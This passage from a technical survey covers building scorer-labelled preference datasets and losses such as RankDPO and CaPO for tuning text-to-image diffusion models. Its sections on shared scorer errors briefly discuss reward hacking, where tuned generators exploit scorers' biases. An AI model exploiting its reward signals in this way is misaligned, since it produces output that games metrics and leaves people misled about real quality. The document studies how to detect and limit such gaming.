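| 8 | 800,000 | 28 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 1.6 million | 120 | 3.53 |
| 32 | 3.2 million | 496 | 4.14 |

Going from 16 to 32 candidates doubles the computation but widens the gap by only 17%. Lee and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 candidates and chose 16 as a good compromise between computation and improvement. Their method also benefits from a large batch because it estimates each image's win rate against all the others.

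Part of the gap is scorer error, because the top image out of 32 is often one the scorer overrates. If true quality and the scorer's errors are independent and have equal variance, half the average gap is error, however many candidates there are.

### Sampler settings and resolution

Most generators use classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by an amount set by the guidance scale. Kirstain and colleagues found that when an early version of SDXL made both images, users usually preferred the one made at a scale of 9 to the one made at 3. So if the candidates for a prompt are generated at different scales, the labels will partly reflect a preference for strong guidance.

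Lee and colleagues avoided this by fixing the settings for each generator. They used 50 steps for both, with a guidance scale of 7.5 for SDXL and 5.0 for SD3-Medium. For SD3-Medium they also shifted the time steps towards the noisy end, replacing each t with

3t / (1 + 2t)

This moves the halfway point, t = 0.5, to 0.75, so the sampler spends more of its 50 steps on very noisy images.

A builder can get more variety from one generator by varying the prompt's wording as well as the noise. Kirstain and colleagues added phrases such as "award-winning, professional, highly detailed" to users' prompts and used PickScore to select among the resulting images. People preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. But if the winning image came from an embellished prompt and the training dataset stores the plain one, the generator learns to add that polish even when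 users don't request it.

The images should match the resolution that the tuned generator normally produces. Pick-a-Pic's images are 512 pixels on each side, while SDXL and SD3-Medium work at 1,024. *Linear-DPO* trains SD3-Medium on a high-quality subset of HPDv3 instead of Pick-a-Pic, citing Pick-a-Pic's low resolution and limited visual quality.

### Editing or reusing existing images

Two images from different generators differ in almost everything, so a label can't show which difference mattered. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, make pairs that differ less by editing a flawed image:

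1. LLaVA-Critic, a vision-language model trained to evaluate, writes a critique of how an image fails to match its prompt.
2. Another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, turns the critique into two or three instructions of at most eight words each.
3. ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a given picture, redraws the image using the original as its guide. Its text input is the prompt plus the instructions.
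4. ImageReward scores both versions, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred image.

The last step is necessary because only about 60% of the edits scored higher than the original. The rest still form pairs, with the edited version as the rejected image.

Zhao and colleagues made 100,000 of these edited pairs and used them for a second round of Diffusion-DPO, after a first round on 100,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compared this with training on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. ImageReward's average score was 0.44 with the edited pairs and 0.36 without them, but the team had also used ImageReward to label those pairs. PickScore, which they had not used for labelling, was nearly the same, at 20.75 with the edited pairs and 20.74 without them. For SDXL, adding the edited pairs lowered PickScore slightly, from 21.92 to 21.89, and the team saw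 no significant general improvement in visual quality. Edited pairs look like a workable substitute for some human-labelled ones, though the evidence comes entirely from scorers.

The cheapest option is to rescore an existing collection of images. Zhao and colleagues did this with 100,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, replacing the human choices with ImageReward's. Existing images sometimes come with usable human choices. Ma and colleagues made pairs from 331,955 images that Midjourney users had generated, and used those users' selections as labels. However, reused images keep the resolution and faults of the generators that made them.

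### What the images and labels cost

Karthik and colleagues compare the cost of Syn-Pic with an estimate for Pick-a-Pic's second version.

| | Pick-a-Pic v2 | Syn-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| Images | 1,025,015 | 232,000 |
| Preferences | 959,000 human choices | One ranking of four images per prompt |
| Generating the images | Not counted | $185.60 |
| Labelling | $47,950 | Under $20 |
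| Total | $47,950 | Under $205.60 |

Labelling is cheap because each of the five scorers needs only a few hours on one GPU. GPT-4o, a commercial vision-language model, would have cost over $450 just to process the images. Nearly all of Syn-Pic's cost is image generation, at $0.0008 per image. At that rate, CaPO's 1.6 million images would cost $1,280 to generate.

For the same number of pairs, human labels would cost about 85 times as much as Syn-Pic. Syn-Pic's rankings contain 348,000 pairs, six for each prompt, and human choices on that many pairs would cost $17,400 at $0.05 each. The ratio between the two datasets' total costs is more than 230 because the human-labeled dataset is larger. Its size is slightly uncertain because *FestDPO* gives a count of 851,293 pairs, which probably leaves out ties. That count would lower the dataset's estimated cost to about $42,600.

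A bigger problem with the comparison is that nobody paid the $47,950. Pick-a-Pic's users were volunteers who wanted to make pictures, which Kirstain and colleagues present as an advantage over paid crowd workers. The comparison leaves out what was presumably the real expense, running the app and generating a million images.

The price of $0.05 comes from a different task in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023), in which annotators rated one image on two five-point scales, for realism and for prompt match. The median time was 18 seconds, so the pay was about $10 an hour. Choosing between two images is usually easier, as Otani and colleagues note, so it might cost less. But they collected three ratings per image, and three judgements per pair would triple the estimate to $143,850.

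Other studies paid very different amounts. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) reports paying $0.02 per multiple-choice question, based on a rate of $16 an hour. *GenEval* (2023) reports paying $3,600, including platform fees, for 6,000 annotations, or $0.60 each, but each annotation was a series of questions that took one to two minutes.

| Source of the price | Price per judgement | Cost of 959,000 judgements |
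|---|---|---|
| *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* | $0.02 | $19,180 |
| Otani and colleagues | $0.05 | $47,950 |
| *GenEval* | $0.60 | $575,400 |

Scorer labels are far cheaper than human labels at any of these prices, and they are quicker to collect. Otani and colleagues needed 30 hours to collect 15,000 human annotations, and at that pace 959,000 would take about 80 days.

The comparison also omits the human judgements used to train the scorers. Four of Syn-Pic's five scorers learned from such judgements, about 2.28 million in all. At $0.05 each, these would cost roughly $114,000, more than twice the estimate for Pick-a-Pic.

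Where good scorers already exist, $200 is a fair guide to the cost of one more dataset, because a builder can download the scorers for free and reuse them whenever better generators appear. The cost would be higher in a field that has no good scorer yet, since someone would first have to collect human judgements. EditHF, the scorer behind *EditHF-1M*, comes with a human-feedback dataset on the scale of a million.

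### Computing time

Generating and labelling Syn-Pic took 10 GPU-days on A100 data-centre GPUs, and tuning SDXL on it took about 6 more. The $205.60 total for the 10 GPU-days implies a price of about $0.86 per GPU-hour. At $2 an hour, the dataset would cost $480 and the training about $288 more.

Karthik and colleagues estimate that Diffusion-DPO training on Pick-a-Pic takes 30 GPU-days. They give 64 to 95 GPU-days for methods that optimise a scorer's output directly, even with the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 512 pixels. These figures cover only training, so they should be compared with Syn-Pic's 6 GPU-days, though anyone starting from scratch would need all 16. Some alternatives need similarly little compute. SPO, another preference-tuning method, took 5 GPU-days, but its DSG score was 74.73, barely above untuned SDXL.

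Adding more labels may not help much, even when they are cheap. *DeDPO* (2026) reports an experiment that combined a small, fixed set of high-quality labels with a growing number of synthetic labels from a Qwen vision-language model. Ordinary DPO improved only marginally as the synthetic labels increased, and sometimes got worse. DeDPO, a version of the loss designed to correct for errors in synthetic labels, did better at every size tested.

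## Combining scores into rankings and pairs

Turning scores into preferences is simple with one scorer. The builder sorts the candidates for each prompt, then marks the top one as preferred and the bottom one as rejected. Lee and colleagues made pairs this way from 16 candidates per prompt, and Shen and colleagues did the same for inpainting, the task of filling in missing parts of an image. Keeping only the best and worst of 16 images discards the other 14, but the wide score gap makes the label more reliable. Neighbours in the ranking might differ by only 0.2, which on a Bradley–Terry scale gives the higher one a 55% chance of being preferred.

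### The cost of relying on one scorer

Lee and colleagues tuned SDXL with ordinary DPO three times, using a different scorer each time to choose the pairs. MPS measures overall preference, VQAScore measures how well an image matches the prompt, and VILA rates an image's beauty from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. The table gives each tuned generator's win rate against untuned SDXL under each of the three scorers.

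| Scorer that chose the pairs | Win rate by MPS (%) | By VQAScore (%) | By VILA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| VQAScore | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| VILA | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 |

The generator tuned on VILA's pairs won 81.8% of comparisons scored by VILA but only 46.4% of those scored by VQAScore, so its images had become prettier but followed prompts slightly less well. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes a cat sitting on a box with a drawing of an elephant on it. After tuning with VILA, the generator made the whole picture look like a drawing, when only the elephant should have been one.

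Pairs chosen by VQAScore barely raised VQAScore itself, to 50.6%, so a scorer that measures the right thing doesn't guarantee much progress on it.

In *BalancedDPO*, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They relabelled Pick-a-Pic pairs using only HPS, a scorer in the same family as HPSv2. The generator tuned on these pairs beat the original on 89.9% of prompts when scored by HPS, but on only 14.5% when scored by LAION Aesthetic.

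The best scorer can depend on the generator. Shen and colleagues tuned two inpainting models on pairs ranked by different scorers, then had GPT-4 grade the tuned models. Pairs ranked by PickScore worked best for BrushNet, raising its grade from 79.4 to 82.7, while pairs ranked by HPSv2 worked best for FLUX.1 Fill, raising its grade from 83.9 to 84.7. An ensemble of scorers came second for both models, with grades of 82.2 and 84.6.

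### Adding the scores

To compare ways of combining scorers, suppose a generator has made four images for the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", and three scorers have rated them.

| Image | Overall preference | Prompt match | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.88 | 6.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 0.50 | 4.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.60 | 5.0 |

A and B both follow the prompt well, and B is prettier. C has by far the highest score for overall preference and the lowest scores for everything else.

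A weighted sum multiplies each score by a chosen weight and adds the results. With every weight set to 1, C comes first with 8.80, followed by B with 8.18, A with 7.40 and D with 5.80. C wins because the overall-preference scores span 3.3 points and the prompt-match scores span only 0.4. If prompt match gets a weight of 10, B wins. At a weight of 50, A wins and C drops to last.

So changing the weights can move C from first to last, and there is no obvious way to set them. Lee and colleagues add that the best weights may differ between prompts.

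Some good all-round images can't rank first under any weighted sum of scores. Suppose two scorers give three images scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided images always gets at least 5, while the balanced one gets 4.

A common fix is to normalise each scorer's scores before combining them, by subtracting the average score for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation, so that every scorer's scores have the same spread. In the example, this ranks B first, then A, C and D. Normalising removes the units but can inflate trivial differences. If all four images had prompt-match scores between 0.89 and 0.91, normalising would stretch them to the same spread as the scores in the table.

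Normalised scores still need weights, even if the weights are equal. *ParetoSlider* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, where adding several rewards together produces a generator with one fixed trade-off between them.

### Average rank and win counting

The builder can also use only the order of the scores. In the average rank method, each scorer ranks the images from 1 to 4, and the builder averages each image's ranks. Image A ranks second, first and second, for an average of 1.67. B averages 2.00, C 3.00 and D 3.33.

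Karthik and colleagues used win counting for Syn-Pic. Each scorer compares every pair of images, and an image gets a win whenever its score is higher. With n scorers and k images, the combined score is

φ = wins / (n(k − 1))

The denominator of φ is the number of comparisons each image takes part in, which is 15 for Syn-Pic and 9 in the example. Image A wins 7 of its 9 comparisons, B wins 6, C wins 3 and D wins 2, so their φ values are 0.78, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.22.

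This is the same order as average rank, and it always will be when no scores tie. An image that a scorer ranks first out of four has three wins from it, an image ranked second has two, and so on. In general,

φ = (k − average rank) / (k − 1)

The method ignores the size of each lead. A's lead of 0.02 over B on prompt match counts as one win, and so does C's lead of 2.5 over A on overall preference. This keeps one scorer's extreme numbers from dominating the ranking, but it also means that tiny and possibly meaningless differences can decide the result.

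The ranking of two images can also depend on which others are present. If we add two poor images to the example, with beauty scores of 5.8 and 6.2 and the lowest scores on everything else, B now has 12 wins and A has 11, although their own scores haven't changed.

Tamboli and colleagues apply a related rule, a majority vote, to each pair separately. In the example, A beats B by two votes to one, and D beats C by the same margin, so C comes last. Majority votes work for labeling single pairs, but they don't always produce a ranking. If three scorers rank three images as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

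### The calibrated score

Lee and colleagues keep some information about margins by converting scores into expected win rates. For N candidates, the calibrated score of image i under one scorer is

R(x_i) = the average of σ(r(x_i) − r(x_j)) over the other N − 1 images

For each scorer, CaPO computes a calibrated score, which is the image's chance of being preferred to another candidate for the same prompt according to that scorer. With several scorers, CaPO averages their calibrated scores.

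The sigmoid needs scores on a Bradley–Terry scale, but VQAScore is a probability. If two images have VQAScores s and s′, Lee and colleagues set the first image's chance of winning at s / (s + s′). For A against B, this is 0.90 / 1.78, or 0.506. They apply the sigmoid directly to VILA's ratings. The same calculations give these results for the example.

| Image | Overall preference | Prompt match | Beauty | Average |
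|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

B now ranks first because its clear lead in beauty outweighs two narrow losses to A. C's huge overall-preference score still helps it, but the benefit is limited because a win rate can't exceed 1.

The sigmoid gives the correct win rate only if the scores are on the scale used in the scorer's training. If a scorer was trained with cosine similarities multiplied by 100, a raw gap of 0.02 between two images becomes 2, and the win rate is σ(2) = 0.88. Without the multiplier, it is σ(0.02) = 0.505, almost no preference. A builder who leaves out the multiplier will get calibrated scores close to 0.5 for every image, and that scorer will have hardly any influence on the average.

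Multiplying scores by a very large number pushes every comparison to nearly 0 or 1, so the calibrated score becomes a count of wins. With a very small multiplier, the sigmoid is close to a straight line, and the averages rank images much as a plain sum would.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that scorers have equal influence. Under the formula for VQAScore, an image must score twice as high as another to reach a win rate of 0.67 against it. In the example, the calibrated scores for prompt match range from 0.39 to 0.58, while those for overall preference range from 0.23 to 0.94. The full formula raises both VQAScores to a power, which could widen the range, but Lee and colleagues found that a power of 1 worked well.

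With only one scorer, calibration never changes the order of the images, so best-against-worst selection picks the same pair with or without it. Calibration does change the gap between the two images' scores, which CaPO's loss uses as a training target.

### Frontier selection

CaPO's other way of handling several scorers avoids ranking all the images on one scale. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer. The method has four steps:

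1. Collect the images that no other image dominates. These form the upper frontier.
2. Collect the images that dominate no other image. These form the lower frontier.
3. Remove duplicates, since an image can belong to both.
4. Draw a preferred image from the upper set and a rejected one from the lower set.

In the example, A leads on prompt match, B on beauty and C on overall preference, so all three are on the upper frontier. A and B both dominate D. C doesn't, because D is better on prompt match and beauty. The lower frontier therefore contains C and D. Removing the duplicate takes C out of the preferred set, which leaves A and B to be preferred over D. (Lee and colleagues' description doesn't settle whether C could still serve as a rejected image. The comparison below assumes that it couldn't.)

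Frontier selection needs no weights, and a single extreme score can't decide the outcome. It also ignores the size of score differences, so an image that leads narrowly on one scorer is as eligible as one that leads by a wide margin.

A preferred image doesn't always dominate its rejected partner. Suppose two scorers give four images scores of (10, 1), (9, 0), (1, 10) and (0, 9). The first and third images form the upper frontier, and the second and fourth form the lower one. The method can pair (10, 1) as the preferred image with (0, 9) as the rejected one, even though the second scorer rates the rejected image eight points higher. *GPDPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, is stricter and forms a pair only when one response dominates the other.

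Frontiers also become less selective as the number of scorers grows. If three scorers rated 16 images independently, an average of about 6.5 images would be on the upper frontier. With five scorers, about 12 would be, and at least half of those would also be on the lower frontier. Real scorers agree more often than independent ones would, so their frontiers are smaller, but the method is likely to work best with a few scorers that measure different things.

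The table compares the results of all the methods on the invented scores.

| Method | Order, best to worst | Resulting pair | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | C, B, A, D | C over D | Nothing, but the widest-ranging scorer dominates |
| Sum of normalised scores | B, A, C, D | B over D | How much the images really differ |
| Average rank or win counting | A, B, C, D | A over D | Margins |
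| Majority vote | A, B, D, C | A over C | Margins and the size of the majority |
| Average calibrated score | B, C, A, D | B over D | Part of the largest margins |
| Frontier selection | A and B above D | A or B over D | Margins, and images on both frontiers |

### How the methods compare in training

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of using MPS, VQAScore and VILA together. The first added the calibrated scores and paired the best image with the worst. The second was frontier selection. The third tuned a separate generator for each scorer instead of combining scores, then merged the three networks by interpolating between their weights.

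The table shows win rates against the untuned generator, with ordinary DPO and with CaPO's own loss.

| Generator and loss | Method | By MPS (%) | By VQAScore (%) | By VILA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, DPO | Summed scores | 57.2 | 52.1 | 71.9 |
| | Merged models | 56.5 | 52.2 | 74.3 |
| | Frontier selection | 58.1 | 52.9 | 78.6 |
| SDXL, CaPO | Summed scores | 61.2 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| | Merged models | 59.4 | 52.8 | 77.6 |
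| | Frontier selection | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| SD3-Medium, DPO | Summed scores | 55.3 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| | Merged models | 56.1 | 54.7 | 63.4 |
| | Frontier selection | 56.7 | 53.2 | 68.7 |
| SD3-Medium, CaPO | Summed scores | 57.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| | Merged models | 59.4 | 54.9 | 67.6 |
| | Frontier selection | 59.0 | 55.7 | 69.3 |

Using several scorers fixed the main problem with using VILA alone. SDXL tuned with DPO on pairs chosen by frontier selection scored about 3 points lower on VILA than SDXL tuned on VILA's pairs, but 6.5 points higher on VQAScore. It even scored 2.3 points higher on VQAScore than the generator tuned on VQAScore's pairs.

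Frontier selection matched or beat summed scores in every comparison, but most of its advantage was in beauty. On SD3-Medium with DPO, it led by 13.7 points on VILA and only 0.4 on VQAScore. One possible reason is that VILA's ratings differ little between images of the same prompt, so the sigmoid turns them into win rates near 0.5, which have little effect on how the sum ranks images. Frontier selection uses only the order of the ratings, so small differences in VILA's ratings matter as much as large ones in MPS's.

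Merged models were close behind, and on SD3-Medium they sometimes did better. But they require one training run for each scorer.

All these win rates come from the same three scorers that chose the training pairs. Lee and colleagues also used those scorers to decide which saved version of each generator to keep, testing on some of the prompts in Parti, a public collection. The final SDXL test also drew its prompts from Parti, which probably inflates the SDXL results a little.

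Evidence from outside the three scorers is positive but weaker. CaPO raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.59 and SD3-Medium's from 0.68 to 0.71. In a study with 200 prompts and five raters per pair, people chose the tuned SDXL's image 54.5% of the time and the tuned SD3-Medium's 53.5% of the time. VILA's 79.2% for SDXL greatly overstates the raters' preference.

Tamboli and colleagues tested other combinations on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used HPS, CLIPScore, PickScore and LAION Aesthetic both to label Pick-a-Pic pairs and to judge the results.

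| How the four scorers chose the label | By HPS (%) | By CLIPScore (%) | By PickScore (%) | By LAION Aesthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| One scorer at random per training step | 83.8 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 38.0 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

Majority vote won on every measure, but this is weaker evidence for voting than it seems. The method also replaces the reference model with the current generator every 100 steps, which lets the generator move further from where it started. Without those replacements, majority-vote labels gave win rates of only 63.0%, 60.9%, 47.1% and 53.9%. The single-scorer runs were also erratic. A generator trained on PickScore's labels won just 43.8% of comparisons scored by PickScore, less than a generator trained on LAION Aesthetic's labels.

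### Ties and close pairs

Two raw scores rarely tie exactly, but the combining rules treat ties differently. Syn-Pic's rule gives neither image a win, while Tamboli and colleagues' rule arbitrarily gives the vote to whichever image is listed first.

Ties in the combined result are more common. With five scorers and four images, φ can take only 16 values. If the scorers ranked the images independently at random, any two images would tie about 9% of the time. RankDPO includes the difference in φ as a factor in each pair's weight, so a tied pair has no effect on training.

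An even number of voters also causes ties. Four scorers voting at random would split two against two on 37.5% of pairs. An odd number avoids this as long as every scorer votes.

Near-ties are a bigger concern because win counting treats them as full wins. In the invented example, A came first only because of two differences too small to mean much. If the builder treats prompt-match scores within 0.05 of each other as equal, A and B have 6 wins each. If the builder also ignores the gap of 0.2 in overall preference, B leads by 6 wins to 5.

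*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) handles near-ties by dividing each scorer's range into 100 bins and treating two images as equal if they fall in the same bin. This is easy to apply, but two almost identical scores can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Counting two images as tied unless their scores differ by a minimum amount avoids that problem.

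A dataset builder can drop pairs with close scores. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but the contrasts are then more obvious, and the dataset captures fewer of the subtle differences that separate two good images.

### Pairs on which scorers disagree

The strictest filter keeps only the pairs on which every scorer agrees. Jang and colleagues tested it on Pick-a-Pic, using the original human choice plus labels from LAION Aesthetic, CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. The filter discarded 82% of the pairs and kept 18%. Five independent coin flips would all match only 6% of the time, so the labels agree somewhat, but not a lot.

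They then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary DPO on equal amounts of three kinds of data. The average covers six scorers, and the table also shows the two not used for filtering.

| Training pairs | Average win rate (%) | By ImageReward (%) | By MPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five labels agree | 78.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Chosen at random | 66.7 | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| Labels conflict | 59.0 | 56.6 | 61.9 |

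For a fixed amount of data, keeping only the pairs on which scorers agree clearly improves results, even when measured by scorers that weren't used for filtering. But this test uses only scorers to judge the results, so it can't reveal a bias in the filter. If a person chose an image for a reason the scorers miss, at least one scorer will probably disagree and the filter will remove the pair, leaving the part of human preference that scorers already capture.

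Jang and colleagues' own method keeps the conflicting pairs. During training, the generator receives an extra input indicating whether the image won, lost or tied on each of the five labels. This raised the average win rate to 81.1% on random pairs and 77.0% on conflicting pairs alone.

### Errors that scorers share

Combining scorers helps because their separate mistakes can cancel out, but a mistake they all make remains. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for language-model judges, and the same mathematics applies to image scorers.

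Suppose J scorers have errors of equal size, and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is ρ. Averaging their scores then reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent scorers would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Five scorers are worth | An unlimited number would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

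Image scorers are likely to share errors when they share a backbone or training data. Three of Syn-Pic's five scorers (PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS) are built on CLIP. Together they supply 60% of the comparisons in its win counts, and they could decide any majority vote by agreeing with each other. VILA and LAION Aesthetic were both trained on AVA, a collection of rated photographs, so using both counts that collection's ratings twice. Combining scorers with different backbones, training data and scoring criteria would add more independence than adding another CLIP-based preference scorer.

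Generating more candidates makes shared errors worse. Afrin and Shihab show that the upper limit on the expected overrating grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of candidates. Going from 4 to 16 candidates raises that limit by 41%.

Shen and colleagues' first ensemble reduced the individual scorers' biases in brightness and colour but still led to reward hacking, so they developed a calibrated version to reduce the hacking further.

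Disagreement between scorers is a poor warning sign. If every scorer overrates glossy skin by the same amount, their scores agree perfectly and the average is still wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate such a shared error from real quality, so detecting it takes outside evidence, such as human judgements. One noisy outside judge isn't enough, because its mistakes look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, preferably an exact check and a separate judge. For images, these could be an object count and a panel of people.

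## Training on pairs and on ranked lists

Scores for four candidate images from the same prompt contain more information than a single preference pair can record, and the training loss determines how much of it is used to train the generator. Diffusion-DPO uses only the order of two images. RankDPO, which Karthik and colleagues developed for Syn-Pic, uses the order of the whole list. CaPO's loss uses the size of the gap between two scores.

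These losses all act on the same quantity, which papers call the implicit reward. It is h(x) = −s(x), where s(x) is the change in denoising error that appears in the Diffusion-DPO loss. A positive h means the tuned model denoises the image better than the reference model does. The Diffusion-DPO loss for one pair is then −log σ(β[h(x_w) − h(x_l)]).

### The RankDPO loss

A list of four images contains six pairs. Adding up their six Diffusion-DPO losses would treat a mix-up between third and fourth place as seriously as one between first and last, so RankDPO weights the pairs using a formula from research on ranking search results. Image 1 is the best in the list, and φ is the share of comparisons an image won when the scorers voted.

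1. Give each image a gain, G = 2^φ − 1, which runs from 0 to 1.
2. Give each image a discount, D = log(1 + rank), which grows down the list.
3. Weight each pair by the difference in gains times the difference in inverse discounts: Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|.
4. Add up the weighted Diffusion-DPO terms over every pair in which image i ranks above image j:

L = −Σ Δ_ij · log σ(β[h(x_i) − h(x_j)])

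(The published formula sums over i > j, which would make the worse image the winner if one took it literally. The accompanying text makes the intended direction clear.)

Suppose all the scorers agree on the order, so φ is 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With natural logarithms, the first two steps give these values.

| Rank | φ | Gain | Discount | 1 / discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 1.443 |
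| 2 | 2/3 | 0.587 | 1.099 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.260 | 1.386 | 0.721 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.000 | 1.609 | 0.621 |

The pair ranked first and last has a weight of 1.000 × (1.443 − 0.621) = 0.82. The pair ranked third and fourth has a weight of 0.260 × (0.721 − 0.621) = 0.03, about a thirtieth as much.

| Pair | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.82 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.06 |
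| 3 and 4 | 0.03 |

RankDPO is a list loss, but the three pairs that include the best image hold 86% of the total weight, so it mainly trains the model to separate that image from the others.

The weights also determine how hard training pushes each image at the start, when every h is 0. Each pair then raises the better image's h and lowers the worse one's in proportion to the pair's weight. The pushes add up to +1.57 for the first image, +0.01 for the second, −0.57 for the third and −1.02 for the fourth. The second image gets almost no push because its loss to the first has nearly as much weight as its two wins combined. If all six pairs had equal weight, the pushes would be in the ratio 3, 1, −1, −3, and the second image's h would clearly rise.

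Each weight depends only on the labels, so a builder can compute the weights once before training. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter much, since changing it multiplies every weight by the same number.

RankDPO raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.61 and SD3-Medium's from 0.70 to 0.74. SDXL improved most on prompts for two objects, from 0.74 to 0.86. On prompts that specify where objects should be, its score fell from 0.15 to 0.14.

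### How much the list loss adds

Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL on Syn-Pic with five objectives to find out which part of the recipe was responsible. Fine-tuning on winners is ordinary diffusion training on the preferred images alone. Weighted fine-tuning uses all the images but weights each by its HPSv2.1 score. The gain-weighted version of DPO uses the gains from step 1 without the discounts.

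| Objective | DSG | Share of RankDPO's DSG gain (%) | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SDXL | 74.65 | 0 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 76.56 | 41 | 85.45 | 0.78 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 77.02 | 51 | 85.55 | 0.79 |
| DPO | 78.84 | 91 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| DPO with gain weights | 79.15 | 98 | 87.43 | 0.82 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 100 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

On DSG, RankDPO scores 4.61 points higher than untuned SDXL. Fine-tuning on winners achieves 41% of that improvement and ordinary DPO achieves 91%, so most of it doesn't require the list loss. On Q-Align, DPO achieves all of RankDPO's improvement. The list loss's weights look more useful on VQAScore, which also helped to label the data. DPO achieves only 61% of the improvement there, but nearly all of the rest comes from the gain weights rather than the discounts. The discounts add 0.11 on DSG and 0.09 on VQAScore,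 which is too little to mean much without repeated runs.

In the human evaluation, people compared images for 450 prompts and preferred RankDPO's to those from untuned SDXL and from a version tuned with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic. They didn't compare RankDPO with ordinary DPO on Syn-Pic, so the evaluation doesn't show which of those two people would prefer. A builder who already has working DPO code therefore loses little by keeping it, at least with lists of four.

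### CaPO's finite target

The size of a score gap matters for a different reason. Diffusion-DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap in h widens, however wide that gap already is.

Human labels partly restrain this because people disagree. If 70% of people prefer the first of two images, the average loss is lowest when the sigmoid equals 0.7, which means a β-scaled gap of about 0.85. Widening the gap further raises the loss on the other 30% of labels by more than it lowers the loss on the majority. But a scorer labels a given pair the same way every time, so repeating its label adds no disagreement. Conflicting labels on similar pairs may still incidentally restrain the model.

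CaPO replaces the open-ended loss with regression. Lee and colleagues train the gap in implicit reward to equal the gap in calibrated score R, the average predicted win rate:

L = (R(x_w) − R(x_l) − β[h(x_w) − h(x_l)])²

In the bicycle example, images B and D had average calibrated scores of 0.59 and 0.35, a gap of 0.24. If β is 10, the loss reaches zero when the gap in h is 0.024.

| Gap in h | Diffusion-DPO loss | CaPO loss |
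|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.024 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.59 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 7.62 |

Past 0.024, CaPO pushes the model back, while Diffusion-DPO keeps pushing it further. Calibrated scores lie between 0 and 1, so a pair's target is below 1 even when one image scores far higher, and near 0 when the two are nearly equal. This limits the change that training aims for when a scorer greatly overrates one image.

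However, the target fixes only the difference between the two images, so a model that got worse at denoising both could still match it exactly, just as it could lower the Diffusion-DPO loss.

Lee and colleagues also tested identity preference optimization, or IPO, which uses the same kind of squared loss but sets the target to 1 for every pair. The table shows the results for SDXL with pairs chosen using VILA, the beauty scorer that doesn't use the prompt.

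| Loss | Win rate by MPS (%) | By VQAScore (%) | By VILA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 |
| IPO | 53.3 | 48.5 | 76.1 |
| CaPO | 54.1 | 49.6 | 83.1 |

IPO reduced prompt match less than DPO did, but it also improved beauty less. CaPO did best on both measures. CaPO also beat DPO when the pairs were chosen using MPS (61.1% to 58.5% on MPS) and when they were chosen using VQAScore (53.2% to 50.6% on VQAScore).

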